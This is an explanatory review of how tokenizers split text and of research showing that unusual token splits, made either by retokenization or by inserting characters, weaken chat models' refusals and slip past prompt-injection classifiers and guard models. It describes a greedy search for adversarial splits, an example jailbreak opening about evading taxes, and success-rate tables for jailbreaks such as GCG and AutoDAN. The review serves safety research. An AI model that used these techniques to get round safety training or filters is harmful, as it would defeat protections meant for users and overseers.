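# Non-canonical tokenization and token-boundary manipulation as ways around language model safety

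## How tokenizers split text, and two ways to change the split

A tokenizer turns text into the numbers a language model computes with. It splits the text into tokens, each a word, part of a word or a single character, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model receives only these numbers, not the letters. The tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, so nearly everything a model has learned, including when to refuse a harmful request, comes from one split of each text. Many other splits would spell the same text. Researchers have found that an unusual split can weaken a model's refusals and can get harmful text past the filters around the model, while the model still largely understands the text.

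A language model can only process units that have a number, so it needs a finite vocabulary of numbered units. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) reports that translation models at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, which left out every other word. German illustrates the problem because its speakers form long words, such as the one for "sewage water treatment plant", by joining shorter ones. A vocabulary of single characters would cover every word, but it would make sequences much longer and so increase running time. Tokens of intermediate size keep common words whole and build rare ones from parts.

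### Byte-pair encoding on a toy word

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the method that Sennrich and colleagues proposed, began as a data compression algorithm. It has a learning phase and an encoding phase. In the learning phase, the program splits a body of text into characters, counts all adjacent pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new token and records the merge. It repeats the counting and merging until it reaches a chosen number of merges, which is the only setting. Sennrich and colleagues used 59,500 merges for one vocabulary and 89,500 for another.

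Their toy version learns from four words, "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", with a dot to mark the end of each word. The first four merges are r with the dot, l with o, lo with w, and e with "r·". To encode a new word, the program starts from characters again and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lower", which does not occur in the training list, goes through these stages:

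1. Characters only: l, o, w, e, r, ·
2. After the first merge: l, o, w, e, r·
3. After the second: lo, w, e, r·
4. After the third: low, e, r·
5. After the fourth: low, er·

No merge joins "low" to "er·", so the word comes out as two tokens.

The order of the merges determines how a word is split, and the result sometimes looks odd. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing" even though its vocabulary contains both "Th" and "ing". GPT-2 numbers its merged tokens in the order of its merge list, and "hing" is 722 while "Th" is 817, so the h is already part of "hing" when the tokenizer reaches the merge for "Th". The same paper lists models that use BPE, including OpenAI's line from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, Meta's first three Llama generations and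 Google's Gemma, so the details of this algorithm matter for a large share of the safety results.

Before any merging, a step called pre-tokenization cuts the text at spaces, and the merges then run inside each piece. Sennrich and colleagues ignored pairs that cross a word boundary simply to save computing time. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that because BPE tokens do not cross spaces, a word between two spaces always gets the same token or tokens, whatever surrounds it. Modern BPE tokenizers usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and attach the space to the front of the word that follows. Papers often print that space as an underscore, so "_cat" stands for "cat" with a space before it. The vocabulary can contain "_cat" and "cat" as separate entries.

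### WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece is the tokenizer of BERT, a Google model that many small text classifiers are based on. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it splits text at spaces and punctuation, then works through each word from the left, each time taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches the next characters. The prefix ## marks a token that continues a word, so "johanson" may become "johan" and "##son".

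At each step, the procedure takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the next letters, without checking whether the rest of the word can be split. Suppose the vocabulary holds a, abcdx, ##b, ##c, ##cdy and ##dz, and the input is "abcdz". The first token is a, because abcdx differs from the input at the fifth letter. The program then takes ##b, ##c and ##dz. If no entry matches the next letters, as at the z in "abcz", the program replaces the entire word with a single "unknown" token.

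Unigram, which Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, introduced, picks the most probable split of the text. Each token $x_i$ in the vocabulary has a probability $p(x_i)$, which the program estimates from training text, and the probability of a split is the product over its tokens:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_M) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} p(x_i)$$

The tokenizer outputs the split with the highest product of token probabilities, which the Viterbi algorithm, a standard search method, finds without trying every candidate. Unigram also builds its vocabulary in the opposite direction from BPE. It starts with far more candidate tokens than it needs, calculates how much worse it would fit the training text without each one, and removes the least useful, perhaps a fifth of them per round, until the vocabulary reaches the right size. It always keeps single characters so that every word can still be written.

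Adding one letter to a word can make the algorithms split it differently. Suppose an s is added to the front of "table", and the vocabulary contains the single letters plus "stab", "table" and "le", but not "stable". (Word marks are left out here.) Longest match from the left produces "stab" and "le", which loses the token "table". For Unigram, suppose each single letter has probability 0.02, "table" 0.0005, "stab" 0.00001 and "le" 0.005. The product is 0.00001 for "s" and "table", which is 200 times the 0.00000005 for "stab" and "le", so Unigram keeps "table" whole. With BPE, the result depends on the merge list. If s and t merge before t and a do, "table" can no longer form. These probabilities are invented and a different set could reverse the outcome, but text classifiers do differ by tokenizer in how easily an added letter fools them.

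### Canonical and non-canonical splits

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, supply the definitions that most of the safety work relies on. Let $x$ be a text and $\mathcal{V}$ a vocabulary. A tokenization of $x$ is any sequence of tokens from $\mathcal{V}$ whose concatenation is exactly $x$:

$$v = (v_1, \ldots, v_m), \quad v_i \in \mathcal{V}, \quad v_1 \circ v_2 \circ \cdots \circ v_m = x$$

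The canonical tokenization of $x$ is the one sequence that the tokenizer itself produces. Any other sequence of vocabulary tokens that spells $x$ is non-canonical. For example, the Llama 3 tokenizer splits "penguin" into [p, enguin], but "peng" and "uin" are also in the vocabulary, so [peng, uin] is a valid way to write the same word. Both splits have two tokens, and neither follows the structure of the word. The first is canonical only because the merge rules lead to it.

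Vieira and colleagues give a round-trip test for whether a token sequence is canonical. The test decodes the tokens to text and runs the tokenizer on that text. The sequence is canonical if the tokenizer returns the same tokens. For example, [peng, uin] decodes to "penguin", which the tokenizer splits into [p, enguin], so [peng, uin] is not canonical.

The two versions look identical to a person but are different inputs to the model. Kudo illustrates this with five splits of "Hello World" and their token numbers. One split, "_Hell/o/_world", becomes 13586, 137, 255, and another, "_He/llo/_world", becomes 579, 10115, 255, so they share only the last number. Kudo was writing about translation systems, but *The Tokens Remember* (2026) likewise observes that two splits of one string lead to different internal computations in current language models.

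Counting the ways to split a text is easy to follow with a small vocabulary. In this example, the string is "_cat", the vocabulary has eight tokens (_, c, a, t, _c, at, cat and _cat), and the count starts from the right-hand end.

- The final "t" has one split.
- "at" has two, since the program can use "at" whole or "a" followed by "t".
- "cat" has three: "cat" whole, or "c" followed by either split of "at".
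- "_cat" has six: the whole string, "_c" followed by either split of "at", or "_" followed by any of the three splits of "cat".

This vocabulary therefore allows six tokenizations of "_cat", at most one of which is canonical. A string of $n$ characters has $n-1$ gaps between characters, and each gap either is a token boundary or is not, so there are $2^{n-1}$ possible splits. For "_cat" that is eight, but two of them use "_ca" or "ca", which are not in the vocabulary. The five letters of "table" allow 16 splits, the figure used in *Joint Optimization for Greedy Longest-match Tokenization* (2026).

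With real vocabularies, the number of possible tokenizations comes close enough to the limit to grow very quickly as text gets longer. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 52 tokenizations of the word "Tokens" under Llama 2's vocabulary. That is more than the 32 that six characters allow, presumably because the tokenizer puts a space mark in front, which makes seven characters and raises the limit to 64. For its own abstract, the paper reports more than $10^{267}$ tokenizations, which is too many to train or test a model on all of them.

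An ordinary tokenizer always produces the canonical split, so non-canonical sequences never appear in the training data, however large it is. The model still assigns every such sequence some probability, usually a tiny one. In the 2024 paper, nearly all the probability for "Tokens" was on the canonical split. One exception was "Hypnopaturist", for which the model gave the canonical split, [Hyp, nop, atu, rist], 0.04 percent of the probability and [Hyp, no, patu, rist] 99.5 percent. Models also generate non-canonical sequences themselves, more often as the output gets longer, and mostly in code and languages other than English. So a non-canonical sequence is unusual, but its presence does not prove that anyone tampered with the input.

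### Retokenization and character insertion

Someone who wants a model to receive an unusual split has two ways to bring it about, and they require different kinds of access.

Retokenization keeps the text the same but changes its token sequence. For example, a person submits the token numbers for [peng, uin] instead of the tokenizer's usual [p, enguin]. This requires giving the model token numbers directly, which is easy when its weights are public and it runs on one's own computer. It doesn't work when a service accepts only text, because the service's tokenizer then produces the canonical split. *Adversarial Tokenization* acknowledges this limit for closed models.

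In character insertion, a person adds a space, a letter or a symbol to the text, and the ordinary tokenizer splits the word in a different place. The person needs only a text box. With BPE, a space is the most dependable choice. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) points out that pre-tokenization cuts at the space before the program looks up any merges, so a new split is certain and every original letter survives. With the toy merges from earlier, changing "lower" to "lo wer" makes the program encode two words. The first becomes "lo" and the end-of-word dot, and the second becomes "w" and "er·". The token "low" no longer appears because l, o and w are not in the same word.

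Adding a letter to the front of a word is less certain to have an effect, as the "table" example showed, but the change is easier to miss. In *TokenBreak*, Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) change "above" to "habove", which most readers would take for a typo.

The round-trip test detects a retokenized request but not one with inserted characters, whose tokens are the canonical ones for the altered text. A defender has to look for inserted characters in the text itself. Retokenization keeps the wording fixed, so any difference in the model's behaviour must come from the split. Inserting a character changes both the wording and the split, so researchers have to do extra work to separate their effects.

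### The safety measures at stake

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, using a very large collection of it. Safety training comes afterwards, uses much less data, and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers commonly fine-tune the model on example answers, then train it on human preferences between answers. For the second step they use either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model on pairs of better and worse answers. According to *Adversarial Tokenization*, none of the current methods account for non-canonical splits.

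Text classifiers are small models that label text. Schulz and colleagues tested nine classifiers built to detect spam, toxic comments, or prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model do something it is not supposed to do. A prompt-injection classifier checks text before it reaches a chat model and blocks what it flags. It has its own tokenizer, which may split the text quite differently from the chat model's.

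A guard model does a similar job using a full language model, fine-tuned to judge whether a prompt or response is safe under written guidelines. Meta's LlamaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma are two examples. In the versions that Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck tested, LlamaGuard shares its tokenizer with Llama 3 and ShieldGemma shares its tokenizer with Gemma 2, so a token sequence made for either chat model can also be given to its guard model.

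Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack works, but they define success differently. Schulz and colleagues count an attack as successful when a classifier misses a text it had caught before the change, and they exclude texts it missed from the start. Li and colleagues have another language model judge whether the response was harmful. When they compared three such judges, the success rate for the same trained model differed by up to 18 percentage points, although the judges ranked the trained models in the same order.

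## What models still understand when text is split unusually

A retokenized request is useful to an attacker only if the model can still follow it. The model might not, because it learned from canonical tokens, and two ways of splitting the same word, such as [peng, uin] and [p, enguin], can have no tokens in common. Zheng and colleagues gave models retokenized versions of ordinary test questions, rather than harmful requests, and found that the better models kept most of their ability.

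The experiments used three instruction-tuned models: Qwen-2.5-7B from Alibaba, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. Their developers had trained them on example instructions and answers after pretraining. The models are small by current standards, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The 20 benchmarks cover school science, general knowledge, common sense, reading and mathematics. Eleven are multiple-choice, and nine require the model to write its own answer.

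Every model was tested on each benchmark with three kinds of split. The first was canonical. The second randomly cut the canonical tokens into smaller ones, with every possible way of cutting them equally likely. (This method never produces [peng, uin], because it keeps the canonical boundary after the p.) The third gave every character its own token.

The study reports retention, which is the score on an unusual split as a percentage of the canonical score. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Qwen scored 87.3 with canonical tokens and 81.2 with random splits, a retention of 93 percent. The averages over all 20 benchmarks were:

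| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These figures somewhat overstate how much the models understood, because a model can guess on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, a four-option exam in many subjects, Llama fell from 68.2 to 56.6 when the text was split randomly and to 44.2 when it was split into single characters. With single characters, Llama retained 65 percent of its original score, but blind guessing would score about 25, which is 37 percent of the original. OLMo came closer to guessing, falling from 85.4 to 36.4 with single characters on the easier of two sets of school science questions.

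The models with higher canonical scores also retained more of their performance when text was split unusually, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models are generally more robust. Three models from three developers are weak evidence for this, since they also differ in tokenizer and training data.

All three models retained more of their performance when they wrote out an answer than when they picked a multiple-choice letter. Zheng and colleagues think this is because the models write canonical tokens even after a non-canonical question, so as an answer gets longer, more of the text in the model's context is tokenized canonically.

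### Finer splits, and tasks that improve

To test whether finer splits reduce performance more, Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout, which runs normal BPE but skips each merge with a fixed probability. They set that probability at values from 10 to 90 percent. Skipping more merges leaves more and shorter tokens. They divided the number of tokens in each result by the number in the canonical sequence, so splitting "_cat" into four single characters instead of one token gives a ratio of 4. Retention generally fell as the ratio rose, and the trend across tasks was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

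Splitting text into single characters improved performance on some tasks. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks that depend on individual letters or digits and tested Llama-3.1-8B on them. With the text split this way, the model's score rose from 66.5 to 73.5 percent on counting a letter in a word, from 49.7 to 57.4 percent on writing words whose first letters spell a given acronym, and from 68.6 to 82.9 percent on choosing the right description of a piece of code.

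The largest gain was in adding and subtracting 10-digit numbers, where accuracy rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. Llama's tokenizer cuts a number into groups of three from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as commas do, which gives 8, 492, 079 and 913. The last group then always holds the hundreds, tens and units, and the group before it holds the thousands. With groups from the left, the place value of each group depends on the number's length.

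The researchers chose these tasks because they expected a different split to help, so the gains can't be used to estimate the average effect. The gains do show that a model sometimes handles another split better than the canonical one.

### How a model reassembles a split word

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for where in a language model the tokens of a split word are combined into a representation of the whole word. A language model processes text in layers, 32 in Llama-2-7B, the model they describe in most detail. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates using the earlier tokens.

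Kaplan and colleagues cut words that are normally a single token into two to five pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked which vocabulary entry the hidden state of the last piece most resembled. If the model had reassembled the word, the state for "ts" would be closest to the entry for "cats". This usually happened from layer 8 onwards. The share of correct matches peaked at more than 80 percent in layer 15 and then declined, possibly because the later layers turn to predicting the next token. For 93.2 percent of the words, at least one layer produced the right match.

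They repeated the test with typos, made by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or adding one. Only about 40 percent of the matches were correct. This suggests that changing a word's letters harms a model's understanding more than changing how the word is split into tokens, at least for single words. In a whole request, a model can also use the rest of the sentence, as a human reader can.

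Models seem to reassemble a split word in two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last piece receives information from the earlier pieces through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. The feedforward parts of the layers, which process each position separately and store much of what the model has learned, then supply the representation of the whole word.

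Kaplan and colleagues tested the second step by splitting words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleting the feedforward updates that carried the whole word. Those updates occurred in about 5 percent of layers. Deleting them reduced the share of words the model recovered from 85 to 18 percent. Deleting the same number of random updates had little or no effect.

In another test, the model had to name the capitals of countries. It got 95 percent right when the country's name was one token and 88 percent when the name was split in two. Deleting random updates lowered the 88 percent to 74, and deleting the updates that carried the country's name lowered it to 41. The model therefore depends on the reassembled word to answer, which explains why it can still use most of its knowledge when a word is split unusually.

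The process doesn't work for every word. Kaplan and colleagues also studied words that the tokenizer always splits because they have no vocabulary entry. They copied the hidden state of the last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. For 22.6 percent of these words, the model never produced the right word, whichever layer the hidden state came from.

### Why instruction-tuned models answer fluently

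Base models, which have only been through pretraining, react very differently to unusual splits. Zheng and colleagues gave base models open-ended instructions split into single characters and measured spelling as the share of output words that are among the 10,000 most common in English. The best base model scored 0.317. When asked for a recipe by someone who likes to host guests, one base model stayed on the right subject but misspelled words, writing "you enjoy haviin gauests at your hoome".

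Two further tests measured understanding separately from writing. In the first, the model had to repeat a word split into single characters, correcting any typos. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as the instruction-tuned version, with 90.8 percent correct against 92.0 percent. In the second, the model saw a misspelled word with its canonical split and a correctly spelled word split into single characters, and had to pick the misspelled one. The base model scored 48.2 percent and the instruction-tuned model 55.8 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent, so neither could reliably tell an unusual split from a spelling mistake.

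Zheng and colleagues conclude that base and instruction-tuned models both treat unusually split text as full of misspellings. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same style, so a base model produces misspellings of its own. An instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in normal prose whatever the instruction looks like.

The researchers tested which part of instruction tuning makes a model robust by training a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on instructions and answers several times, changing one thing each time. Standard training gave a spelling score of 0.786. The model stayed robust when they also trained it to predict the instructions, and when they replaced the special chat markers with the plain labels "Question" and "Answer".

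Two other changes removed the benefit. Joining each instruction to its answer with nothing in between lowered the score to 0.070. Keeping the chat markers but splitting ordinary answers in two, with the first half in the user's turn and the second in the model's, gave a score of 0.181. The benefit apparently depends on both a marked boundary between turns and examples in which the second turn replies to the first instead of continuing it. Fluent writing carries over to unusual splits in this way, but refusals, which developers also teach after pretraining, carry over less well.

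### How much comes from pretraining

The word-repetition test shows that a finished base model already recognizes words in unusual splits. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining to see how this develops. They took programming problems, retokenized them at random and recorded the hidden state of the last token at each layer. For layer $\ell$ and alternative split $\mu$, the displacement is

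$$x_\ell^\mu = h_\ell^\mu - h_\ell^0$$

where $h_\ell^\mu$ is the hidden state with the alternative split and $h_\ell^0$ the one with the canonical split. If the model treated all splits of a text as the same input, every displacement would be zero.

Jain and colleagues averaged the displacements over many splits and measured how widely they varied. Both quantities shrank considerably during pretraining without reaching zero, but in the last layer the average displacement grew. Since the model makes its prediction from that layer, a split can still affect the output even after earlier layers have removed most of the difference. Prompts with typos showed the same pattern, so pretraining seems to make models tolerant of disturbed text in general, not only of unusual splits.

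The model's success at solving the problems depended more on later training. Failures on retokenized prompts became less frequent early in pretraining, then dropped sharply when the developers fine-tuned the model on example answers. Jain and colleagues consider fine-tuning the dominant factor. However, failures on canonical prompts dropped at the same two points, so some of the improvement may just reflect better programming ability.

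### Different splits, different answers

Results can depend heavily on the particular split, which average scores don't show. Jain and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B up to 151 splits of each problem, including the canonical one, and had it always choose the most probable next token so that only the split could change the answer. Retokenized prompts failed more often on average, but some led to correct programs that the model never produced from the canonical prompt, even when it was randomly sampled many times.

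In the same experiment, prompts with typos led to more correct programs than retokenized ones. The results of Kaplan and colleagues on single words would suggest the opposite. The two tests are hard to compare because the typos changed one letter per selected token, and only in the written description of the problem. It therefore remains unclear which kind of change harms a model's understanding more.

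*The Tokens Remember* found a similar spread on factual questions when it tried 30 random splits of each prompt. Some splits changed the model's answer and others did not. Splits that kept the answer tended to produce internal states closer to those from the canonical split. In pairs of one split that kept the answer and one that changed it, the split that kept the answer was closer to the canonical one 68 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the model and question set.

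### Languages other than English

Nearly all of these results are for English, which tokenizers handle especially well because so much of their training text is English. Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen on two Chinese benchmarks, where splitting the text into single characters lowered its scores by only 2.0 and 3.6 points. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) covers 27 languages and six tasks, but it measures how well models perform the tasks, not whether they refuse harmful requests.

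Random splits lowered scores by an average of 23.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 percent for Gemma-3-12B, relative to each model's canonical score. Splitting text into single characters lowered them by 41.0, 16.1 and 20.9 percent, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B's 23.8 percent loss is about twice the 12.3 percent that Zheng and colleagues found for the same model in English, but the tasks differ, and Ghosh and Jyothi drew their random splits from all valid tokenizations, not only finer ones.

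The results also bear on two suggestions by Zheng and colleagues. The first, that stronger models are more robust, held within the Qwen3 family. From the 4-billion-parameter version to the 14-billion-parameter one, the loss from random splits fell from 21.1 to 16.2 percent on mathematics and from 14.6 to 10.8 percent on reading comprehension. It doesn't always hold between developers, since Gemma had the highest canonical scores but lost more than Qwen when text was split into single characters. The results count against the second suggestion, that models recover as they write, because random splits did more damage on average to tasks with written answers than to multiple-choice tasks.

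Ghosh and Jyothi link the differences between languages to fragmentation, measured as the average number of tokens per word in the canonical split. They tested the link on science questions in four languages, controlling for whether the model had answered the canonical version correctly. In English, one extra token per word was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the odds of a correct answer on a non-canonical split. The estimate for Chinese was similar, but the drop for Basque and Italian was only 13 to 14 percent. The paper gives a significance test only for English, so the evidence for the other languages is suggestive at best.

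Random splits can do less damage when the tokenizer already breaks a language into very small pieces, because few other splits are possible. Qwen's tokenizer splits Bengali almost character by character. A typical Bengali sentence has a few thousand valid tokenizations with Qwen's vocabulary and around $10^{64}$ with Gemma's. On the science questions in Bengali, random splits lowered Qwen's score by 5 points and Gemma's by 12.

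Unusual splits usually make the input longer, which could lower scores. Ghosh and Jyothi checked this with splits that were at most 5 percent longer than the canonical one. Accuracy still fell from 78.9 to 71.1 percent in Hungarian, but only from 83.0 to 81.5 percent in German, and it hardly changed in English and French. The position of token boundaries therefore affects accuracy apart from input length, but much more in some languages than in others.

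### Unusual splits without an attacker

Unfamiliar splits also occur in normal use. Ghosh and Jyothi note that developers sometimes change a tokenizer after pretraining, either removing vocabulary entries to save computation or replacing the tokenizer to suit a new language. If a developer deletes "table" from the vocabulary, the tokenizer has to split the word into smaller tokens, in a way that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. The round-trip test does not flag this case, because the new split is canonical for the altered tokenizer.

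Some developers introduce such splits on purpose. According to Zheng and colleagues, during training DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some tokens that combine several punctuation marks, so that the model would cope better when a prompt ends partway through such a token.

Models also sometimes generate non-canonical sequences themselves. Each token a model generates becomes part of its input, so an unusual split stays there for the rest of the answer. Software that then saves the answer as text and tokenizes it again for the next turn restores the canonical split. If the software instead keeps the token IDs, or passes them to another model with the same vocabulary, the unusual split remains, and a log that records only the text will not show it.

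## Choosing a different split of the same text to get past refusals

In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh and colleagues took harmful requests that chat models normally refuse and, without changing any characters, searched for a way to split each one into tokens that would make the model answer. They tested three open models from 2024: Llama 3 (one billion parameters), Gemma 2 (two billion) and OLMo 2 (seven billion). All three gave more useful help with the splits that the search found, and the effect was largest on Llama 3. On the other two models, some attacks that change the wording worked better.

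### Distance between two splits

A request of ordinary length has far too many splits to test one by one, so Geh and colleagues grouped them by distance from the canonical split. They used a version of edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Their version counts each inserted token as one change and ignores deletions.

The distance from one split to another is the number of tokens in the new split that the old split does not have in the same place. Only insertions count, not deletions. Going from [p, enguin] to [peng, uin] deletes both old tokens and inserts two new ones, so the distance is 2. Going from [p, enguin] to seven single letters keeps the p and inserts six letters, so the distance is 6. The distance can't exceed the number of characters in the text. It depends on the direction, because going from the seven letters back to [p, enguin] takes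 only one insertion.

Ordinary edit distance also counts deletions. Geh and colleagues don't count them because they know of no efficient way to draw random splits at an exact distance when every edit counts. Their appendix also offers a shortcut, which counts the token boundaries that one split has and the other lacks. The shortcut is not equivalent to the definition, because it gives 1 for the two splits of "penguin" and the definition gives 2.

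### Drawing random splits at a chosen distance

To sample splits fairly, the researchers used a decision diagram, a compact map of every split of a text. The diagram for "_cat" has five points: one before the first character and one after each of the four characters. Each vocabulary token that appears in the text is an arrow from the point where it starts to the point where it ends. Any route from the first point to the last is a valid split. The eight-token vocabulary used earlier gives six routes.

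The program stores the number of routes from each point to the end, and picks each arrow in proportion to the number of routes that follow it. From the start, it picks "_" half the time, because three of the six routes begin that way. It then picks "c" two times out of three and "at" one time out of two, so the chance of drawing [_, c, at] is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. The other five splits have the same chance.

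Drawing from all splits in this way would rarely produce one close to the canonical split, because most splits are at a distance of around half the number of characters. Geh and colleagues therefore made several copies of the diagram, numbered from 0. An arrow for a token in the reference split stays within its copy, and any other arrow leads to the copy numbered one lower. A route from copy 2 to copy 0 therefore contains exactly two tokens that the reference split lacks.

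Their illustration uses [_c, a, t] as the reference. With the small vocabulary, the six splits fall into these groups:

| Distance from [_c, a, t] | Splits |
|---|---|
| 0 | [_c, a, t] |
| 1 | [_c, at] and [_cat] |
| 2 | [_, cat] and [_, c, a, t] |
| 3 | [_, c, at] |

The diagram stays small even though the number of splits grows very quickly. In tests with Llama 3's tokenizer, the number of arrows grew roughly with the square of the text's length, and diagrams for 20-character texts had fewer than 1,600 arrows.

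### Meaning and refusals as the distance grows

Geh and colleagues first checked how much meaning survives at each distance. They wrote 15 four-option multiple-choice questions of similar length, five easy, five medium and five hard. One easy question was about the capital of France, and one hard question was about the capital of the Brazilian state of Acre. At each distance, they drew 128 random splits and checked whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability.

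Accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew, with no sudden drop near the canonical split. Fifteen questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the trend agrees with the much larger benchmark tests by Zheng and colleagues, in which finer splits generally lowered scores more.

The researchers then did the same with a harmful request for malicious software. At each distance, they drew 16 random splits and generated 32 responses to each. They graded the responses with StrongREJECT, an automated grader whose scores range from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer to 1 for a fully useful one. They chose it because a language model judge often fails to detect responses that neither refuse nor properly answer the request.

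The canonical split tended to have the lowest score, and random splits far enough from it made the models comply more often. Llama 3's score rose with distance and then fell at the largest distances, while OLMo 2's seemed to keep rising. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 gradually loses the meaning of the request and that OLMo 2 retains it more reliably. OLMo 2 retained less than Llama in the benchmarks of Zheng and colleagues, but they used a Llama model with eight billion parameters and Geh and colleagues used one with one billion, so both findings may be right. The test covers a single request, so it shows that random splits can weaken a refusal but not how often they do.

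### Stating the search as an optimization problem

Random sampling wastes effort, since many splits do nothing or make the request hard to understand. Geh and colleagues therefore searched for the split that makes a chosen reply most probable:

$$\underset{v \in \mathcal{T}(x)}{\arg\max} \; p(r \mid q, v)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is the set of all its tokenizations, $r$ is the chosen reply and $q$ is any text before the request. The researchers used only the opening of a cooperative answer as $r$, reasoning that a split which makes one such opening likely will probably do the same for others with a similar meaning. The opening only guided the search, and the model wrote its whole response freely in later tests.

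Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, in *Adversarial [Token,iza,tion]*, a conference poster about the same study, give a mild example. The question is how to evade taxes legally, and the chosen opening for the answer is "Sure, here is how to evade taxes legally". The split shown leaves "How", "do" and "I" whole but cuts "evade" into "eva" and "de", "taxes" into "ta", "x" and "es", and "legally" into "le", "gal" and "ly".

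### Why exact search looks infeasible

The decision diagram can represent every split, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to find the best one. The Unigram tokenizer can find its best split efficiently because each token has a fixed probability, so it only needs to keep the best split of the text up to each point. In a language model, each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so a split that looks worse halfway through may turn out to be the best.

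A similar problem is to decide whether a model assigns any split of a given text a probability above a given threshold. In a 2024 paper, Geh and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Computer scientists know no efficient method for solving NP-complete problems, and most doubt that one exists.

The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a question about tokenization. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions on them, such as "the first is true or the second is false". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. The translated text has one block "abc" for each variable. The vocabulary allows only two splits of a block, [a, bc] for true and [ab, c] for false, so each way of splitting the whole text gives every variable a value.

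The blocks are followed by one letter d for each condition. The proof defines a model that gives each d high probability only if the earlier splits satisfy that d's condition. With the example condition and two variables, three of the four splits of "abcabc" make the next d likely, and [ab, c, a, bc] does not. Some split of the whole text has a probability above the threshold exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding likely splits would also solve the puzzle quickly.

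This result covers the worst case and assumes that a language model can represent any pattern of next-token probabilities. It doesn't establish that the search is hard for a particular model and an ordinary sentence, but the same paper gives some practical evidence that it is. The researchers ran an exact search, limited to one hour, that abandons a partial split once it can no longer beat the best one found. The running time grew exponentially with the length of the text.

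The attack also has a different objective. It looks for the split that makes a reply likely, whereas the 2024 proof concerns how likely the split itself is. *Adversarial Tokenization* describes the two problems only as similar. The poster makes the stronger claim that the attack's own problem is NP-complete, but gives no proof.

### Greedy search

Since exact search looked infeasible, Geh and colleagues used a greedy search. The program starts from some split of the request and computes how probable the model's chosen reply would be after each neighbouring split, meaning each split at distance 2. It then moves to the neighbour that makes the reply most probable, and repeats this for a set number of rounds.

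The word "sloth" from the poster illustrates a step. Llama 3's tokenizer splits it into [s, loth]. The neighbours of this split include [sl, oth], [slot, h] and [s, l, oth], each of which contains two new tokens. If the program moves to [sl, oth], it can reach [sl, o, th] in the next round, although that split is at distance 3 from the original.

Two mathematical results support the method. First, if tokens have a maximum length, the number of neighbours grows at most with the square of the number of tokens. This is because each step can alter the split in only one or two places, and the number of pairs of places grows with the square. A request twice as long therefore has at most about four times as many neighbours, which is manageable compared with exponential growth.

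The second is that some chain of neighbours connects any two splits of the same text. The argument is that a program can undo merges until only single characters remain, then apply the merges that build the other split. This has a small gap, because undoing a merge inserts two tokens but applying one inserts only one, so the result is at distance 1 and is not a neighbour under the definition. The claim holds if splits at distance 1 also count as neighbours. Even then, it guarantees only that a path to the best split exists. A greedy program may not take that path, because the path may pass through splits that make the reply less probable.

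The researchers checked only a random sample of neighbours in each round to save computing time, so a full search might do better. The search also worked better when it started from a random split than from the canonical one. This makes it harder to tell how much the search itself contributed, since random splits alone weakened refusals in the earlier test. The main results compare the search with canonical tokenization but not with random splits.

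### How well it worked

The researchers used three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench with 520 requests, Malicious with 100 and Masterkey with 45. They generated 32 responses to each request and averaged the StrongREJECT scores. They also ran three earlier jailbreaks, as researchers call attacks that get a model to ignore its safety training. All three add text to the request:

- GCG appends a string, often unreadable, that an optimizer builds up token by token.
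- AutoDAN adds text before and after the request and improves it by repeated variation and selection.
- FFA places the request in a fixed template, such as a scene from a science fiction story.

These are the average scores on AdvBench:

| Method | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical request | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| GCG | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
| AutoDAN | 0.060 | 0.429 | 0.239 |
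| FFA | 0.022 | 0.109 | 0.447 |
| Retokenization | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
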